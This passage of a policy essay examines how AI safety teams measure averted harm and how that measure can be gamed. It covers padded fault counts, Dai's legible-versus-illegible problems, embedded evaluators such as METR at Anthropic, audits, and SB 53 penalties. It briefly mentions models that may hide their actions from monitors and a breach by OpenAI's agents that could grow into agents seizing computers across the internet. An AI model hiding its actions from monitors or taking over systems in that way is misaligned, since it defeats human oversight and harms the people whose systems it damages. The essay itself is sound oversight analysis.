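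The company can have reasons to overstate or understate the figure. A large number makes the company look careful, which may help with regulators and recruits. But it also shows that the company had built something dangerous, which is awkward just before a launch or a share sale. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by lowering every figure.

A company can also mislead with a true statement. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that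 "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company with a wide range of estimates for averted harm could likewise publish only the end it prefers.

### How the measure can corrupt the work

Once budgets or bonuses depend on averted harm, a team has reasons to change what it does as well as what it reports. It could pad its count by logging one fault as several. For example, if an AI assistant deletes files when a user asks it to "tidy", "clean up" or "sort" a folder, the team could log three faults instead of one.

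A safety team could also exaggerate how bad each fault was without anyone lying. A reviewer who can't tell whether a data leak would have cost $1 million or $10 million may lean towards $10 million because she has just spent a month fixing it.

The most damaging change would be in what reviewers look for. Suppose a reviewer has 400 hours. She could find and fix 100 routine faults at four hours each, and document $10,000 of averted harm for each, or $1 million in total. Or she could spend the time investigating whether the model hides its actions from its monitors. That work has a 5% chance of uncovering a problem whose repair would avert $1 billion of harm, an average of $50 million. But 19 times out of 20 she will have nothing to report, and even if she succeeds, sceptics can say the harm would never have happened. If her pay depends on the documented total, she will probably choose the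 routine faults, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee who neglects whatever the employer can't measure.

### Legible and illegible problems

In 2025 the computer scientist Wei Dai made a more radical argument, that work on easily understood safety problems can do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. They are unlikely to allow an AI system to be released while they know that such a problem remains. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release the system without solving them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concluded that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

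Suppose a model has an obvious fault and a hidden one that would do $200 million of harm, and researchers have a 10% chance of finding the hidden fault in each month before release. If the team fixes the obvious fault immediately instead of after two months, the company launches two months sooner. The chance of finding the hidden fault in time falls by 19 percentage points, which adds $38 million in expected harm. In its report, the team would count the harm averted by the quick fix but not this added harm.

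The main objection is that leaders don't wait for obvious problems to be fixed either. One critic pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies would launch anyway, fixing an obvious fault doesn't delay the launch and makes the model safer. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies sometimes wait, at least when a model does worse than its predecessor on their own tests.

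Others distrust any argument that we shouldn't do something useful because people might respond badly to it. Researchers may also need to solve legible problems first. Dai attributes a version of this reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which work on today's models builds the knowledge needed to align much more capable ones. And some problems that everyone understands persist because they are expensive to solve.

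Dai's strong claim depends on how companies decide when to launch, which probably varies. A weaker version requires only the incentive described above. A team that reports averted harm will tend to fix the faults that leaders already worry about, and leaders may then take a large reported total as reassurance about dangers nobody has studied. A company could partly offset this by giving reviewers credit for making new kinds of fault measurable. OpenAI, for example, made sycophancy measurable only after its flattering update.

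### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Hiding or misreporting test results | The company's control over what evaluators publish |
| Audit of a sample of decisions | Padded counts and inflated severity | Faults nobody looked for, and honest disagreement |
| Criteria fixed before testing | Changing the rules after seeing the results | Badly chosen rules |
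| Publishing needless holds | Reporting only successes | Inflated estimates for each success |
| Penalties for false statements | Inventing facts | Optimistic guesses, and silence |

### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

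Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

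Anthropic has begun to carry out its commitment. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they evaluate and to hold no shares in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

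METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what this kind of access can achieve. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

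Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other limits that METR disclosed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

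Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. If so, publishing them might increase the danger the evaluators were assessing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. A similar arrangement, in which an independent board could read the classified files, exposed the weak claims about telephone surveillance.

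The strongest criticism concerns METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic socially and financially, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its government supervisors away.

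These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use was too weak to reveal much about overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders still can't tell whether METR has softened other criticisms to keep its access.

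A law could remove the company's power to end the arrangement. In November Amodei proposed requiring every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the requirement, although he wants AI development to slow much more.

No company has yet asked embedded evaluators to check a figure for averted harm. They could confirm much of the office-assistant entry by rerunning both versions of the model and counting the deleted files. METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and better access should reduce that problem. But evaluators could not learn from internal records how likely a capable group would have been to attempt an attack.

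### Auditing a sample of decisions

Auditors could test a safety team's figures without being based at the company. They could pick some of the team's decisions, read the evidence and estimate the averted harm themselves before looking at the team's answer. If their total came to 40% of the team's, readers could reduce the whole report's figures accordingly, much as inspectors cut Medicare's claimed fraud savings.

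Suppose a team logs 200 catches in a year and has inflated 20 of them. Auditors who check 20 at random have an 89% chance of picking at least one inflated entry. But if a single rare disaster makes up 99% of the harm the team claims to have prevented, the same sample has a 90% chance of missing it. Auditors should check every large entry and sample only the small ones. They should also sample the models that the team approved, because a list of catches leaves out what the team missed.

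An audit also needs people who can judge safety work consistently, which is hard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. For each research question, four researchers independently scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The resulting benchmark tests how well AI models can pick the proposal the experts preferred. To estimate how often the experts agreed with one another, Baig and colleagues compared one pair's preferences with the other's.

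| Which judgements | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, when researchers felt strongly confident | 68% |
| Final set of 92 comparisons, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Two researchers who tossed coins would agree about 50% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and researchers make mistakes independently, 53% agreement means each researcher is right about 62% of the time, since 0.62² + 0.38² is about 0.53. A majority vote of five such researchers would be right about 72% of the time. A panel helps less if its members share training and blind spots.

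The 77% figure overstates the experts' agreement, because it covers only comparisons that someone had judged confidently and by a wide margin. Some disagreements were substantive, such as whether a technique would work, while others arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. AI models are not yet a good substitute for the experts. The best one Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

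TASTE is indirect evidence, since choosing between research proposals is different from judging how much harm a fault would do. But it suggests that an auditor's disagreement with one estimate is weak evidence of inflation. It is more useful to look at how often auditors give the lower figure across many estimates. If they and the team differed only by chance, the auditors' figure would be lower about half the time. It would be lower for at least 18 of 20 estimates in only about one audit in 5,000. Even that result wouldn't prove dishonesty, because a team tends to fix the faults it happened to overestimate.

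### Criteria fixed before testing

A company can limit its own discretion by deciding in advance which results will stop a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development or deployment, but notes that companies may update them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new laws increasingly build these policies into reporting requirements. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer that makes a material change to its policy must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

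A safety team could also set its accounting rules before testing begins, by writing down what counts as one fault, how much each kind of loss is worth, and how soon users would probably have noticed a fault. That would make it harder for the team to count one fault as three.

Outsiders gain little from review rules that aren't published. In August 2026 the US government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public doesn't know which models it covers or what thresholds apply.

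A published rule can also be wrong. *Declare and Justify* (2024) examines a common plan in which developers test for early signs of a dangerous ability and stop if they find any. Developers who follow this plan assume that testers will have time to notice the early signs and act before the full ability appears. *Declare and Justify* argues that developers should state and defend such assumptions openly. Even if they do, nobody can write a criterion for a danger they haven't thought of, and people can disagree about whether a model has met a criterion, as METR and Anthropic did over the early-warning threshold.

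### Publishing needless holds beside catches

A report that includes only confirmed faults doesn't show how much delay the team's false alarms caused. Two teams might each report 40 confirmed faults. If one investigated 50 suspicions to find them and the other investigated 400, the first raised 10 false alarms and the second raised 360. If each false alarm delayed a launch by half a day, the first team's would have caused five days of delay in total and the second team's 180.

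A team can count suspicions that further testing failed to confirm, but selective observation still hides most needless holds. When the team holds back a model with a confirmed fault, it can't observe whether the fault would have hurt anyone. It can use its own probabilities to estimate how many such holds were needless. In the model entry, the chance that the hold was needless was 99.7%.

Publishing the number of needless holds gives readers a reason to trust a team's other figures, because it puts the team at a disadvantage and makes it harder to list only successes. But managers could misuse this number by punishing every needless hold. Reviewers would then either stop raising doubtful cases or call a fault "confirmed" on weak evidence. Managers should instead weigh the delays from needless holds against the harm at stake.

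### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 already forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which may be too little to deter them. A company that avoided a $30 million delay by falsely reporting that it had fixed a fault would still save $29 million after paying the maximum penalty for a single violation.

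The law also exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An invented test result would violate the law, but an optimistic guess about attackers probably would not. Securities law is a little stricter. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. A company that published a figure for prevented harm in such a document would be wise to publish its method too.

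Ordinary liability does little to make a safety team's figures on averted harm credible, because a lawsuit over carelessly caused harm needs a victim and averted harm has none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new AI laws should leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, and that liability alone can't ensure safety. Tougher penalties might also lead companies to publish nothing about averted harm, and they already published almost nothing about it in 2026.

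### The case against demanding a number

For some harms, explaining how they would happen may be a better argument than giving a figure. If executives will delay a launch only when they see a figure, they will give priority to dangers that someone can count, and no audit can correct that. Frances Kelsey had no estimate of birth defects when she held back thalidomide. In 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole, the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans because chemists had explained how the gases destroy ozone.

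Amodei's argument for slowing down is largely of this kind. The July breach by OpenAI's agents did little economic damage, but he argued that more capable agents with similar faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability, but critics can still examine each step, such as whether the agents would become that capable, whether developers would have corrected their faults by then, and whether defenders could stop them.

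People who take this view want a company to explain the mechanism, commit in advance to holding back any model that shows the relevant ability, and keep that commitment. This approach would not rely on a number, so the team could not gain by inflating one.

A plausible story can justify almost any delay. A rule for holding models also implies an estimate, because a company that accepts a delay is acting as if the hold lowers the risk by at least the break-even amount. Unless the company states that estimate, nobody can challenge it or compare the delay with a less burdensome precaution. Lifland thinks the current state of risk assessment science makes disputed judgements about blocking models unavoidable, but he would rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

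Break-even figures offer a partial compromise because they don't require a team to invent a probability. If the disaster Amodei described would cost $200 billion, a delay that cost $2 billion in total would break even if it lowered the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. A team could publish that threshold with its explanation of the mechanism and the rule it had set beforehand.
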